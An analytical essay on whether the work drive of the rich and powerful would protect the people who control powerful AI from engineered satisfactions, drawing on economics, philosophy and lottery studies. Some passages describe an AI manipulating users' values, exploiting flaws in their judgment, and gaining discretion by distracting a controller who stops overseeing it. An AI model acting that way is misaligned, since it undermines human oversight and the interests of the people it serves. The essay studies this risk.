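# Why founders, politicians and the very rich keep working, and whether the same drives would protect those who control powerful AI

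## The argument from people who keep working

Warren Buffett, the American investor who built the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, was one of the richest people in the world and still ran the company at 95. For years he said he loved the job too much to quit, as Funk (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett, Berkshire Hathaway’s 'Oracle of Omaha' and billionaire philanthropist, dies*.

Many founders sell one company and start another, many heads of government run for another term past the usual retirement age, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin returned to work there after leaving. People like this usually say that work gives them a purpose that money never did, so having money doesn't weaken their drive.

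Their example has become a reply to a fear about artificial intelligence. Powerful AI may one day produce pleasures and satisfactions far stronger than anything now on sale, and the people in charge of it might lose themselves in them. But if a fortune could not tempt such people away from their desks, the reply goes, better entertainment will not do it either. In steps:

1. Founders, leading politicians and the very rich could already have any comfort they wanted.
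2. Most of them keep working.
3. So comfort does not absorb such people.
4. The people who control powerful AI are people of this kind.
5. So engineered satisfaction would not absorb them either.

Comfort here means the material ease that money already buys, such as housing, service, travel by private jet, entertainment, and not having to earn a living or look at a bill.

Absorption means giving an activity so much attention that one stops attending to what one controls. A gambler who lets the family firm's letters pile up unopened is absorbed. Merely having a pastime does not count. Fore's *Retired Warren Buffett spent his evenings glued to YouTube* reports that Buffett played bridge for as many as eight hours a week and spent his late evenings watching old commercials and Uzbek talent shows. He did not neglect Berkshire as a result.

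Engineered satisfaction is an experience that people or an AI design to satisfy a desire without the outcome the desire normally aims at. One example is a simulated crowd cheering a speech that no real person heard. The extreme case is "wireheading", the direct production of bliss in the brain. A review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls today's nearest approximations, such as drugs and pornography, "tawdry and shallow", but says a version that really worked would be neither. Engineered satisfaction therefore differs from extra comfort, and step 5 has to justify reasoning from one to the other.

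A controller is a founder, chief executive, director or public official with real authority over a powerful AI system. The term includes a chief executive who can halt the training of a new model, but not the engineer who carries out the order.

### What kind of evidence bears on each step

Whether these people could afford any comfort they liked depends mostly on how rich they were and what those comforts cost. Buffett was worth $158 billion, by Fore's figure, when he died in December 2026, after giving away at least $66 billion in stock. He lived in a house he bought in 1958. Politicians are a harder case because many are not rich. Their access to comfort depends on what the office supplies (residences, staff, transport) and what they could earn by leaving it.

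Stories like Buffett's, however many there are, cannot show that most people who make a fortune or win high office keep working. That requires counting how many kept working out of everyone who did either, including those who then sold up and disappeared from the news. Leaving them out is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain visible after others have dropped out. Readers of a magazine that profiles ten working founders can't tell from it how many others sold their companies and retired.

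The argument also makes a causal claim, that comfort does not stop such people from working. But billionaires were unusual before they had a billion dollars. Someone who would have been content with a million probably stopped there, so few billionaires are people of that sort, whatever money does to a person's appetite for work. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises from who enters a group and would appear even if being in the group changed nobody. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on whether advanced AIs would settle for a modest share of the available resources, illustrates this by noting that some people do stop working after their first million, and that this does not prevent Elon Musk from existing.

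To separate the effect of money from the traits of the people who tend to get it, researchers need cases where people receive money almost by chance. Lotteries come closest, and inheritances are a rougher substitute. Theories of motivation also matter, because someone who works for admiration might respond to a windfall quite differently from someone who works because the problem is interesting.

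Whether the people who control AI are the same kind of people as those who keep working depends on who holds authority over the strongest systems, how they got it, and whether their successors will get it the same way. Founding a company selects for people who will take risks and work hard for years, but an heir may not have gone through that selection. Berkshire's new chairman, Buffett's son Howard, took the post under a longstanding succession plan after 33 years as a director, and his father's appetite for running a conglomerate is not a sound basis for inferring his own.

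There is no direct evidence for the last step, because nobody has yet experienced engineered satisfaction of the strength in question. The indirect evidence comes from experiments that offer people or animals a substitute for the thing they want, and from histories of powerful people who did lose interest in what they controlled.

### The worry that the argument answers

The fear owes much to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. He set it out in two short posts of December 2018, which the online forum LessWrong files under the heading *Human-AI Safety*. He started from a familiar weakness of machine learning. A system that learns from examples can behave well on inputs like those examples and badly on inputs unlike them, a failure engineers call distributional shift. Worse, someone who searches for inputs that fool the system can usually find them. These are called adversarial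 examples, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels that makes an image classifier misidentify the object.

Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to lack the same weakness. People formed their sense of what is good and worth wanting in a narrow range of circumstances, and it may give more or less random answers outside that range. The wiki entry *Human safety problem* puts this bluntly, describing a human as safe only in having "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs". Wei Dai called such failures "human safety problems".

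The posts were unsettling because the AI in them need not be hostile. An AI that sincerely tries to help could give people power so quickly that their moral development fails to keep up. It could produce extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. It could also offer options that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, such as more addictive successors to video games and social media. Suppose a person asks an AI to find out what they would most like, and the AI tries things and watches the response. The option that draws the strongest response may be the one that serves the person best, or it may exploit a flaw in their judgment. The AI cannot tell which from the response alone, so it is in effect searching for adversarial examples against its own user.

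Wei Dai also described a deliberate version, in which many AIs have different owners and each owner has a reason to use an AI to shift other people's values. Attack looks easier than defence because an attacker can check whether the target has changed their mind, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference.

Readers of the posts objected that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly, so they can notice that a situation is strange and distrust their first reaction to it. Wei Dai accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning act as checks on each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He thought the check was good enough to stop many human manipulators, but doubted that it would hold against a much stronger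 optimiser.

Wei Dai (2019) made the connection to controllers a few weeks later, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Dai argued that a good long-term future depends on getting hard philosophical questions right, and listed the ways this might happen. One hope was that AIs would be "corrigible", meaning roughly that they accept correction and do what their users want, and that enough users would care about getting the answers right. The posts on human safety problems were partly a response to that hope, because it relies on the users' values surviving the process.

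In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more optimistic. He suggested that the people overseeing an AI would think about the risk to their own values, and that a corrigible AI that knew of their concern would take care not to corrupt them. Wei Dai replied, in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, that this arrangement gives the overseers or their companies "tremendous power, which would be corrupting in its own way". He added that a cautious AI would keep asking its overseer questions, and that these questions might themselves corrupt the overseer.

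An older idea explains why some options might be irresistible. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the biological concept of a superstimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing it imitates, to consumer goods. His standard example was the candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food our ancestors could have found. Taste was once a fairly good guide to nourishment, but a candy bar provides the taste without most of the nourishment.

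His more alarming example was online games. At least three people had died after playing for days without rest, and Yudkowsky asked how a game could become so involving that, after 57 hours, a player would choose another hour over food or sleep. He blamed competition between sellers. A firm that makes its game 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a rival's players (his numbers are illustrative), so firms keep making their games more addictive even when this harms the customers whose subscriptions they depend on. He also argued that self-control evolved to handle ancestral temptations and draws on a supply that runs out. Psychologists have since disputed the idea of an exhaustible supply, but the rest of the essay does not depend on it.

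Some of his readers thought he underrated foresight. People who know they cannot resist ice cream can stay away from the shops that sell it, and one keen gamer had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he expected to become addicted. On this view, people mostly need ways to limit their own choices in advance, and only those who underestimate their own weakness have a problem. Someone who controls powerful AI and has a large staff and a full diary would seem well placed to set such limits.

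The argument from people who keep working applies to one item on Wei Dai's list, the irresistible options. It doesn't apply to the persuasive bad arguments, because a president who works sixteen hours a day can still be convinced by one.

### Why the absorption of a controller would matter

When an ordinary player becomes absorbed in a game, the harm falls on the player, an employer and a family. A controller's attention matters more to everyone else, because the controller decides what goals to give a powerful AI, when to release it and whether to switch it off. If the controller stops paying attention, those decisions still come up, and someone or something else makes them.

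Staff will settle many of the decisions that a distracted controller neglects, by continuing whatever they were last told to do. Rivals will settle others by moving first. If the controller already relies on the AI for drafts and recommendations, approving them without reading amounts to letting the AI decide. None of this requires a coup or even a disagreement. Quite possibly, the AI that gains this discretion will also be the one distracting the controller, whether or not anyone intended it. The system best placed to notice the problem would then be helping to cause it.

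A resignation would be much less dangerous. When a chief executive resigns, the board knows it has a vacancy and fills it. An absorbed controller leaves no vacancy, because they still hold the post and their signature still authorizes decisions they no longer think about.

### What "still working" can hide

So we should look for engagement in controllers, meaning that they keep paying attention to the organisation or office they control and making decisions about it. Long hours alone are weak evidence of engagement, since a minister who initials briefs unread may leave the building as late as one who reads them and sends them back with changes. Buffett's last years show that "still working" can describe very different levels of engagement. They are a good illustration because nothing went wrong. He was old, he chose his successor, and he handed over openly.

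Until January 2026, Warren Buffett had attentive control of Berkshire. He was chief executive, decided what the company bought, and once estimated that he spent as much as 80 per cent of his working day reading. People who make this argument mean this kind of involvement when they say someone is still working.

After that he kept working but had little or no control. He still drove to headquarters five days a week, but the final call belonged to the new chief executive, Greg Abel, according to Observer's *Warren Buffett Still Clocking In 5 Days a Week* (2026). He telephoned the colleague who executed Berkshire's trades each morning before the market opened, and he had made "one tiny purchase". In the interview behind Telegraph India's *Buffett in the loop at Berkshire, makes ‘tiny’ new investment*, he said he would make no investment that Abel thought wrong. That article describes him as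 closely involved in investment decisions, while Observer, drawing on the same interview, quotes him as contributing "just a tiny bit". He was also still chairman, with whatever influence that carried, so even this well-reported case is hard to classify as work without control. A survey that recorded only whether he went to the office would have shown no change between 2025 and the spring of 2026.

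This condition could be comfortable enough to last for someone who controls a powerful AI. A person who likes making decisions might be content with a steady supply of decisions that feel important but change nothing, and an AI could presumably provide them. The busy work would then itself be an engineered satisfaction, though it would look like dedication to other people.

The remaining possibility is nominal office, a title without the work or authority it suggests. CBS News' *Warren Buffett stepping aside as Berkshire Hathaway chairman* reports that in September 2026 Buffett became chairman emeritus and kept a seat on the board. Outsiders can at least infer from "emeritus" that the holder has stepped back. They can infer less from the plain title of chairman, which Howard Buffett now holds. Funk describes Howard's task as preserving the company's culture, not running the company.

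## Theories of why people work beyond need

Economists usually explain saving by what the money will buy later. In this account, known as the life cycle model, people save while they earn, spend their savings after they stop, and would ideally die with nothing left. Christopher Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared the model with surveys of American households. With some adjustment it fitted the typical household well, but not the richest 1 per cent. They held far more wealth relative to their income than the model predicts, even when he assumed very patient savers, and they showed no sign of running it down in old age. They also made little use of annuities, which pay an income until death and so suit anyone who wants to spend everything. The average household over 65 held about 55 per cent of its wealth in annuities, state pensions and its home, compared with 10 per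 cent for the richest 1 per cent.

Saving for children looks weak as a general explanation of why the rich save. In the 1992 survey, only 2 per cent of the richest households gave an inheritance as their most important reason for saving, and only 4 per cent put it among their top five. Rich old people without children lacked this motive, yet almost none of them said that they usually spent more than their income. The surveys included few such people, and people may misreport their motives, so some of the rich may well save for heirs.

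### Wealth as a luxury good

Carroll proposed instead that people value wealth itself, or something that comes with it. In his model a person has a lifetime's wealth, w, and divides it between consumption, c, and wealth left unspent, k. They choose the split that makes the sum of two satisfactions, u(c) + v(k), as large as possible:

u(c) = c^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

v(k) = (k + γ)^(1−α) / (1−α), where k = w − c

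The first line gives the satisfaction from consumption, c. An extra dollar of consumption is worth c^(−ρ), so ρ (rho) sets how fast that value falls as consumption rises. If ρ is 2, doubling your consumption cuts the value of one more dollar to a quarter of what it was. The second line gives the satisfaction from having wealth, and α (alpha) sets how fast the value of extra wealth falls. The constant γ (gamma) acts like a small stock of wealth that everyone already has. It keeps the first dollar saved from being very valuable, so people with little money spend all of it. When ρ is larger than α, the value of extra consumption falls faster than the value of extra wealth. Wealth then becomes a luxury good, meaning that people devote a growing share of their resources to it as they get richer.

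The best split makes the last dollar spent worth as much as the last dollar kept, so c^(−ρ) = (k + γ)^(−α). Carroll's example sets ρ at 2 and both α and γ at 1, which simplifies the condition to c² = w − c + 1. (When α is 1, the formula for v becomes a logarithm.) Someone with wealth of 1 spends all of it, someone with 5 spends 2 and keeps 3, and someone with 109 spends 10 and keeps 99. The third person is about 22 times as rich as the second but consumes only five times as much.

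A mild liking for ownership is enough to explain this, provided it fades more slowly than the liking for consumption. Carroll calculated that Bill Gates, then worth about $40 billion, would have had to spend over $10 million a day at a 10 per cent return just to stop getting richer. Buying houses, paintings or sports teams would not have helped, because he would still have owned them.

The economist Joan Robinson complained that one can always invent a utility function to justify any behaviour. Carroll took this seriously and looked at what rich people have said about themselves. The oilman H. L. Hunt said that money was "just a way of keeping score". James Stillman, a financier of the Gilded Age, said that he and his peers wanted power. Others spoke of philanthropy. Carroll argued that these motives, though psychologically different, lead to practically the same saving. This similarity is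 not a problem for predicting saving, but it means that nobody can work out a rich person's motive from their savings.

The model also takes lifetime wealth as given and leaves out hours of work, so it fits an heir who does no work and never spends the capital as well as it fits a founder who still works.

### When a rich person keeps working

A similar comparison can cover time. Let P be the value of what another year's pay would buy. Let J be the value of the job itself, including the status, the power and the activity. Let A be the value of the best other use of the year. A person keeps working while

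P + J > A

If a year's pay is y dollars and an extra dollar of consumption is worth c^(−ρ), then P is roughly y × c^(−ρ). With ρ at 2, a founder who consumes a hundred times as much as she used to values the same salary at one ten-thousandth of what it was once worth to her. P has practically vanished, and her decision depends on J and A. (Lottery winners offer a way to check how much people really cut their work when P falls.)

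Founders complicate this, because a founder's work may add a percentage to a huge fortune rather than a fixed salary. In Carroll's example, an extra 10 per cent is worth about the same to its owner however large the fortune already is, so she still seems to have a financial reason to work. But she will spend hardly any of the extra money. Her gain comes from owning it, which may bring benefits such as a higher score or more control, and that gain belongs in J.

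Suppose that before her company succeeded, a founder got 50 points a year from pay and 30 from the job itself, against 20 from the best leisure she could afford. Now she is a billionaire, and pay gives her only 1 point. The job still gives her 30, and she can afford better leisure, worth 25. She keeps working because 31 is more than 25. Her co-founder is equally rich but gets only 15 from the job, so working gives him 16 points against 25 from leisure, and he leaves. Interviews with billionaires who still work would include her but not him.

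Then someone offers her an engineered experience that supplies some share of J without the job. She would feel the respect, the command and the interest of hard problems, and she would also gain 10 points of ease because the experience involves no lawsuits or 6 a.m. flights.

| Offer | Value of keeping the job | Value of the offer | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beach | 1 + 30 = 31 | 25 | Stays |
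| An experience that supplies half of J | 1 + 30 = 31 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Stays |
| An experience that supplies nine-tenths of J | 1 + 30 = 31 | 27 + 10 = 37 | Leaves |

She breaks even when the experience supplies 70 per cent of J. A more ambitious founder, with a J of 90, would keep working until it supplied 90 per cent. So the more ambitious people are, the better protected they are against poor substitutes. But if the experience supplied all of J, J would cancel out, and any founder, however driven, would be choosing between 1 point of pay and 10 points of ease.

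Her turning down the beach showed that J was above 24, but not how much of J she could get elsewhere. So it may be true both that comfort does not absorb people like her and that something designed to replace the job would.

These numbers overstate her resistance in one respect, because a controller can become absorbed in the experience without resigning. Suppose that 4 of her 30 points come from the title alone. If nobody removes her for neglecting the work, she keeps those 4 points and her pay while her attention goes to the experience. The work itself is then worth only 26 points to her, so a weaker substitute is enough to replace it.

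They may be unfair to her in another respect, because they treat J as a quantity of satisfaction that could come from anywhere. If she wants the company to exist in fifty years, an experience of its existing, however vivid, does not give her that. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a thought experiment about a simulated life, relies on this difference between having something and only experiencing it. How much of J a substitute could supply depends on what J consists of, and older writers had definite and conflicting views about that.

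### The chase

Of these theories, the one in the *Pensées* leaves the most room for a substitute for work. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal wrote the *Pensées* as notes for a defence of Christianity, which he left unfinished when he died in 1662. He traced human unhappiness to the fact that people cannot sit quietly in a room, because when left alone they think about their own condition and find it unbearable. He imagined a king with every pleasure but nothing to occupy him. The king would soon brood on revolution, illness and death, and would be less happy than the lowest of his subjects who had a game to play. Pascal thought high office attracts people because callers arrive from early morning and leave a minister no hour in which to think about himself. Ministers who fall from favour and go home to their country houses are wretched, despite having plenty of money and servants, because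 the callers have stopped coming.

On the view that people work to divert themselves from their thoughts, a billionaire avoids the beach because it would leave too much time to think. Someone who refuses comfort for that reason badly needs diversion, and may be more open than most people to a better kind.

Pascal thought that a diversion needs both a game and a prize that the player has persuaded himself would make him happy. He described a man who gambles every day for a small stake. If you give him each morning the money he might have won, on condition that he does not play, you make him miserable. If you let him play for nothing, he is bored. Pascal's huntsmen spend all day chasing a hare that they would not have bought, and a man who had recently lost his only son was not thinking about the loss at all after six hours of watching for a boar. So an AI that simply gave a founder the feeling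 of having succeeded might fail, and so might a game with nothing at stake. A hard game for a prize that the founder cared about would work, even if the prize were otherwise worthless.

I doubt it would help much that a controller who had ordered such an experience would know the prize was invented. That knowledge might prevent the self-deception Pascal thought necessary.

Pascal thought diversion works only if people deceive themselves about the value of the prize, but some video game players have played for days without rest while knowing that the prizes are invented. A more serious weakness is that he attributed almost every human pursuit to diversion, which makes it hard to imagine evidence against him. He also didn't explain why one person needs an empire when another is content with billiards.

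The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *The Theory of Economic Development*, wrote about a narrower group, entrepreneurs, by which he meant people who put new ways of producing things into practice rather than manage an established business. He argued that if they worked in order to consume, they would soon stop, because each additional unit of a good satisfies less than the one before. Their long hours also leave them no leisure to enjoy what they buy. Yet he said that typical entrepreneurs retire only when their strength gives out. He cited only "experience" for this, not figures, and he presumably would not have counted founders who lost interest early as typical.

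Schumpeter named three motives, and two of them resemble Pascal's chase. One is the will to conquer, which makes business a kind of boxing match, with money to show who won. The other is the joy of creating, or of using one's energy and ingenuity. He thought that arrangements other than private profit could in principle satisfy both, though he complained that social reformers underestimated the difficulty. He had other ways of running an economy in mind, but part of his point also applies to simulations. An AI could keep giving a founder hard problems forever, and solving them would take real ingenuity even if the solutions had no practical effect.

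The will to conquer is harder to satisfy with sycophancy, which is praise given to please rather than because it is deserved. Schumpeter noticed that entrepreneurs value money as a measure of success partly because it is an objective fact, largely independent of what other people think. Someone who wants that kind of proof needs an opponent who might beat them. Unfortunately, a machine can provide that too, as chess programs have for decades.

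### Status and power

The other motive Schumpeter described was the dream of founding "a private kingdom", and usually a dynasty. He thought business success was the closest thing to medieval lordship still available, and that entrepreneurs enjoy the feeling of power and independence just as much when it is largely an illusion. He was describing industrialists who ran real factories and who had less power than they felt they had. But if the feeling keeps them working even when it is mostly false, a better illusion might satisfy them just as well.

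The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the classic argument that ambition has no natural limit in *The Impulse to Power*, the opening chapter of *Power* (1938). He argued that a moderate income can fully satisfy the desire for goods, but nothing can satisfy the desire for power and glory. His examples were Xerxes, who had plenty of food, clothes and wives when he set out against Athens, and Newton, who was already sure of a comfortable living when he wrote the *Principia*. Russell thought that people with a little power wrongly imagine that a little more would content them. The historian Frederic Cople Jaher, whom Carroll quotes, found the same with money. Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson both promised themselves that they would retire at a certain level of wealth, but kept going.

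People with a desire that real life can never satisfy may be especially easy to tempt with engineered satisfaction. Russell observed that other kingdoms limit every earthly kingdom and that death ends all earthly power, while daydreams of triumph have no limit. He thought everyone would like to be God if it were possible. A simulated world need not contain rival kingdoms, so a founder who would accept the feeling of power could have far more of it there than in any company. Only a founder who insisted on power over actual events would have a reason to refuse. Russell also listed love of ease and love of pleasure among the motives that limit love of power. If ordinary pleasures already limit it in some people, much stronger ones might limit it in more.

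Russell distinguished power from glory, remarking that a prime minister has more power and a king more glory, but he thought the two desires could be treated as one for most purposes. The difference matters for whether a substitute would satisfy someone. A person with a status motive wants respect and admiration from other people. A simulated crowd offers something close to that, unless the person cares that nobody is really there. Even then, a small real audience may be enough. The esteem of "five or six neighbours", Pascal wrote, "delights and contents us". A person with a power motive wants to direct events and other people, whether or not anyone admires it, so applause from any source would not satisfy them.

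In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them puts them above others. He thought that growth could satisfy the absolute needs but perhaps never the relative ones, because everyone else keeps rising too. A billionaire who has met every absolute need can therefore still want to be ahead of others. Invented rivals would satisfy that want only in people who don't care whom they are ahead of, and people who compare themselves with one particular competitor probably do care.

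Russell also argued that posts open to everyone go mostly to people who are unusually fond of power, or in the terms used above, people with an unusually large J. A hereditary system, he thought, produces a different kind of ruler. Carroll leaned towards the opposite view, suspecting that most people would save as the rich do if they had the money. Their disagreement matters a good deal for heirs.

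### The future, duty and security

Keynes expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise between four and eight times within a century, and imagined a three-hour working day. He dreaded what people would do with their free time. The rich already had such leisure, he said, and most of those with private incomes and no duties or ties had failed disastrously at it. This was an impression rather than a survey, but it is some evidence against the view that the rich as a class keep working, because Keynes saw many who were idle and miserable.

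Keynes also expected some people to go on blindly chasing wealth "unless they can find some plausible substitute". The substitute would have to suit their temperament, which he called purposiveness, meaning that they care more about the remote results of what they do than about its present quality. His example is a man who does not love his cat, only its kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens.

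A purposive founder prefers future rewards to present ones, so would probably turn down bliss on demand. A grand project whose reward was always a few years off might keep the same founder working indefinitely. Keynes illustrated the type with a tailor from the children's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*, who calls about an unpaid bill of two thousand pounds. A professor offers to make it four thousand if he waits another year. The tailor agrees, as he has every year, and the professor explains that he will go on agreeing until he dies, so the bill will never have to be paid.

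A sense of duty is harder to satisfy with an experience. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), traced modern habits of business to the Protestant idea of a calling, which makes steady work in one's occupation a duty to God. Feeling that you have done your duty is different from having done it, so someone with a calling has a reason to refuse even a perfect experience, and might well see it as a temptation. That reason lasts only as long as they hold the belief, and an AI that could not tempt them might still persuade them that their duty lay elsewhere or that they had already done it.

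Economists have taken a narrower idea from Weber. Carroll named his "Capitalist Spirit" model after a reading of Weber in which people pursue wealth for its own sake. That reading includes no duty to refuse anything, and a person who merely likes being rich might be content with a false bank balance for as long as they believed it.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes left the least room for a substitute for power. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, chapter 11 of his *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that people in general have a "restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. He explained this desire by insecurity, though people often quote the phrase as a remark about greed. Even a man who is content with moderate power and hopes for no greater pleasure has to acquire more, because otherwise he cannot be sure of keeping what he has. Kings, who have the most power, therefore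 work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad.

Feeling safe does not protect someone in this position from rivals. A king who withdrew into a perfect dream of security would lose his kingdom and soon the dream as well, because he would have no one to guard him while he dreamed. A founder who works for Hobbes's reason has cause to stay alert however good such an experience is, and more cause as rivals get closer.

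This protection can fail in two ways. First, the king acts on what he believes about his rivals, so a trusted adviser who told him that all was well could stop him watching them. Hobbes thought that men who judge their own strength by other people's flattery rush into danger and then retreat when they see it. Second, the king might secure his power, and Hobbes wrote that a new desire then follows. Some kings want fame from fresh conquests, others want admiration or flattery for their skill in an art, and others want "ease and sensual pleasure".

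## What sudden money does to work: lotteries and inheritances

The wealth effect on work is the change in work or earnings that having more money causes when pay and character stay the same. Comparing rich people with poor people doesn't isolate this effect. A surgeon with three houses probably works longer hours than a shop assistant who rents a room, but the long hours may have paid for the houses, and the surgeon may have been driven since school. The surgeon also earns far more per hour, and so loses more by going home early.

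A lottery prize comes close to isolating that effect. The day after the draw, the winner has the same employer, wage and temperament as before. In the comparison P + J > A, another year's pay (P) is worth less to the winner and the best leisure they can afford (A) improves, while the job itself (J) stays the same. But people who buy many tickets win more often than people who buy one, and they may differ in other ways too, so a good study compares people who had the same chance of winning.

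### Sweden: small cuts that last

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, used detailed records from three Swedish lotteries to sort players into groups within which only luck decided who won how much. One group was 1,509 people whose savings accounts had each won exactly one fixed prize in December 1990. These accounts paid prizes instead of interest, and about half of all Swedes held one in the late 1980s, so the winners were hardly an unusual group of gamblers. In a subscription lottery, the researchers matched each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets. In the third lottery, which sold scratch cards, lucky players drew their prizes on a morning television show.

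The sample included about 201,000 people aged 21 to 64. Most of them won very little, but almost 1,500 prizes were worth a million kronor (about $140,000) or more. The results depend mainly on comparing people who won large prizes with people who won small ones.

Winners cut their earnings almost at once and kept them lower for more than ten years. For every million kronor won, they earned about 11,000 kronor (about $1,500) less per year before tax, which is 5.5 per cent of average earnings in the sample. Shorter hours explain most of this. Winning a million kronor shortened the working week by 1.3 hours and lowered the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation. The response was much the same for men and women, and for people with and without a degree.

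Cesarini and colleagues estimated the lifetime effect by fitting a model to the first ten years after a win and extending it. In the model, a 20-year-old who wins 100 kronor gives up 17 kronor of after-tax earnings over the rest of their life, while a 60-year-old gives up only 4 because they have few working years left. The estimate for the younger winner is less certain. In a working paper with the same title, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015) looked at winners under 45 twenty years after the draw and found that their yearly earnings were lower by about 2.5 kronor per 100 won, more than twice the usual response. The sample was too small to put much weight on this result, but it is a reason not to assume that a young winner who keeps working for the first few years will carry on unchanged.

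### America: about half the money goes on working less

*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect. It used federal tax records for 90,731 people of working age who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016. These winners were fairly ordinary too, with average wages of about $34,500, close to the figure for all taxpayers of working age. The tax records don't show how many tickets anyone bought, so the researchers compared winners with people who would win in a later year. The two groups' earnings had moved in parallel until the first group won. In the first year after that, the winners' wages were about 10 per cent lower.

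The researchers then converted each prize into the yearly income it would provide if the winner spread it over the rest of their life. For each extra dollar of this unearned income, households earned 52 cents less. A prize worth $10,000 a year would lead a household to earn about $5,200 less, pay about $1,100 less tax on its earnings and spend about $5,800 more. This substantial response is evidence that money affects how much ordinary people want to work.

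The Dutch evidence is closer to the Swedish than to the American. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* (Picchio, Suetens and van Ours, 2015) found that winners of the Dutch State Lottery worked shorter hours but seldom stopped working. Golosov and colleagues estimated that Dutch winners' households earned about 1.35 euros less a year for every 100 euros won, compared with 1.31 per 100 in Sweden and 2.34 in the United States. The margin of error on the Dutch figure includes zero, so it adds only a little to the Swedish result.

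### Why the two countries differ

The headline figures, 52 cents for America and 14 cents for a Swedish winner aged 30, measure different things, so comparing them directly exaggerates the difference. Golosov and colleagues recalculated both on the same basis, changing one assumption at a time.

| Fall in earnings per extra unit of yearly unearned income | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax | 0.52 | 0.33 |
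| Winner's own earnings before tax | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| The same, with an interest rate of 1.5 instead of 2.5 per cent | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Winner's own income from work after tax | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Measuring the response after tax matters most for Sweden. Taxes there are high, so a worker who gives up 100 kronor of gross pay loses much less in take-home pay, and the response looks half as large after tax. Counting only the winner also leaves out spouses, who cut their work too, though by less than the winner.

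Even on the same measure, the Swedish response is about 40 per cent smaller than the American one. Golosov and colleagues take this as a warning against applying one country's figure to another. Part of the gap may come from the method. In their working paper, the Swedish researchers repeated their analysis without the matched groups, using only the size and timing of each person's wins, and got an effect about 50 per cent larger. The American study also relies on timing, and if it had an error of the same size, most of the remaining gap would disappear. But there is no proof of such an error, and the American researchers got practically the same answer when they compared winners with later winners, with people who never won, and with their own earlier earnings.

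In an older survey of Massachusetts lottery winners, Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) estimated that earnings fell by about 11 cents per dollar, which other economists often cited as evidence that extra money hardly affects work. Golosov and colleagues came close to that number using their own data and different assumptions. Ignoring the tax on the prize lowers their estimate from 52 cents to 33, then leaving out the spouse lowers it to 24, and then assuming that the money earns 10 per cent interest lowers it to 13.

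### Cutting back and stopping

For the argument about people who control powerful AI, it matters whether sudden wealth makes people stop working or only work a little less. In the American data, an extra $100,000 of wealth lowered a winner's chance of having a job by 3.7 percentage points on average. Since 79 per cent of winners had been employed two years before they won, most people who win a sum like that go on working.

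Winning $100,000 lowered employment by 5.2 percentage points among winners in the bottom quarter by previous income and by 2.3 points among those in the top quarter. But the top quarter gave up 67 cents of earnings per dollar of unearned income, compared with 31 cents for the bottom quarter. They had more earnings to give up, and they were more likely to cut back on work without quitting.

Winners of less than $300,000 cut their earnings by more than $5.50 a year for every $100 of new wealth, while winners of over $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. Many of the largest winners could still have stopped working altogether, because people can't give up more than they earn, so the response per dollar has to shrink as prizes grow. Someone who earned $35,000 a year, won $4 million and quit would have cut their earnings by less than $1 per $100. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the largest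 winners were more devoted to their jobs.

Among lottery winners who stayed in employment, an extra $10,000 a year raised the chance of moving to a firm with lower average pay by about 2 percentage points, and lowered the chance of moving to a better-paying one by about the same amount. Golosov and colleagues suggest that these winners were accepting less money for more pleasant conditions. This is modest evidence that ordinary people value more in a job than the pay, though they may instead have wanted a less unpleasant way of earning money they still needed.

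### Inheritances and the Carnegie conjecture

Lotteries rarely make anyone as rich as a magnate's child. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie believed that leaving children great wealth deadens their energy, an idea economists call the Carnegie conjecture. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen tested it on American heirs in 1993 and found, as he predicted, that people who inherited large sums left the labour force more often than those who inherited small ones.

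Inheritances are an imperfect test of how wealth affects work because most heirs know the money is coming. Someone who has expected a fortune since childhood may have chosen an undemanding career, or none, long before inheriting it. A study that compares the years just before and just after the inheritance will miss this and underestimate the effect of wealth. If someone grows up expecting to inherit control of a company, much of the effect on their habits may occur before researchers start measuring.

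Heirs also differ from other people in ways that money doesn't explain. Hurst and Lusardi (2004) found that Americans who would later receive an inheritance were more likely to start a business even before the money arrived. Perhaps they had learned the trade from their parents, or could take risks because they expected the money. Either way, receiving the inheritance didn't cause the difference. Comparing lottery winners with heirs gives a rough sense of how much this could matter. In lottery data, Golosov and colleagues found that $100,000 raised the chance that an employee would start a business earning up to $15,000 a year by about half a percentage point, and had no measurable effect on larger businesses. Earlier work on inheritances by Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen had put the overall effect at 3.3 points, though the two studies define a new business differently.

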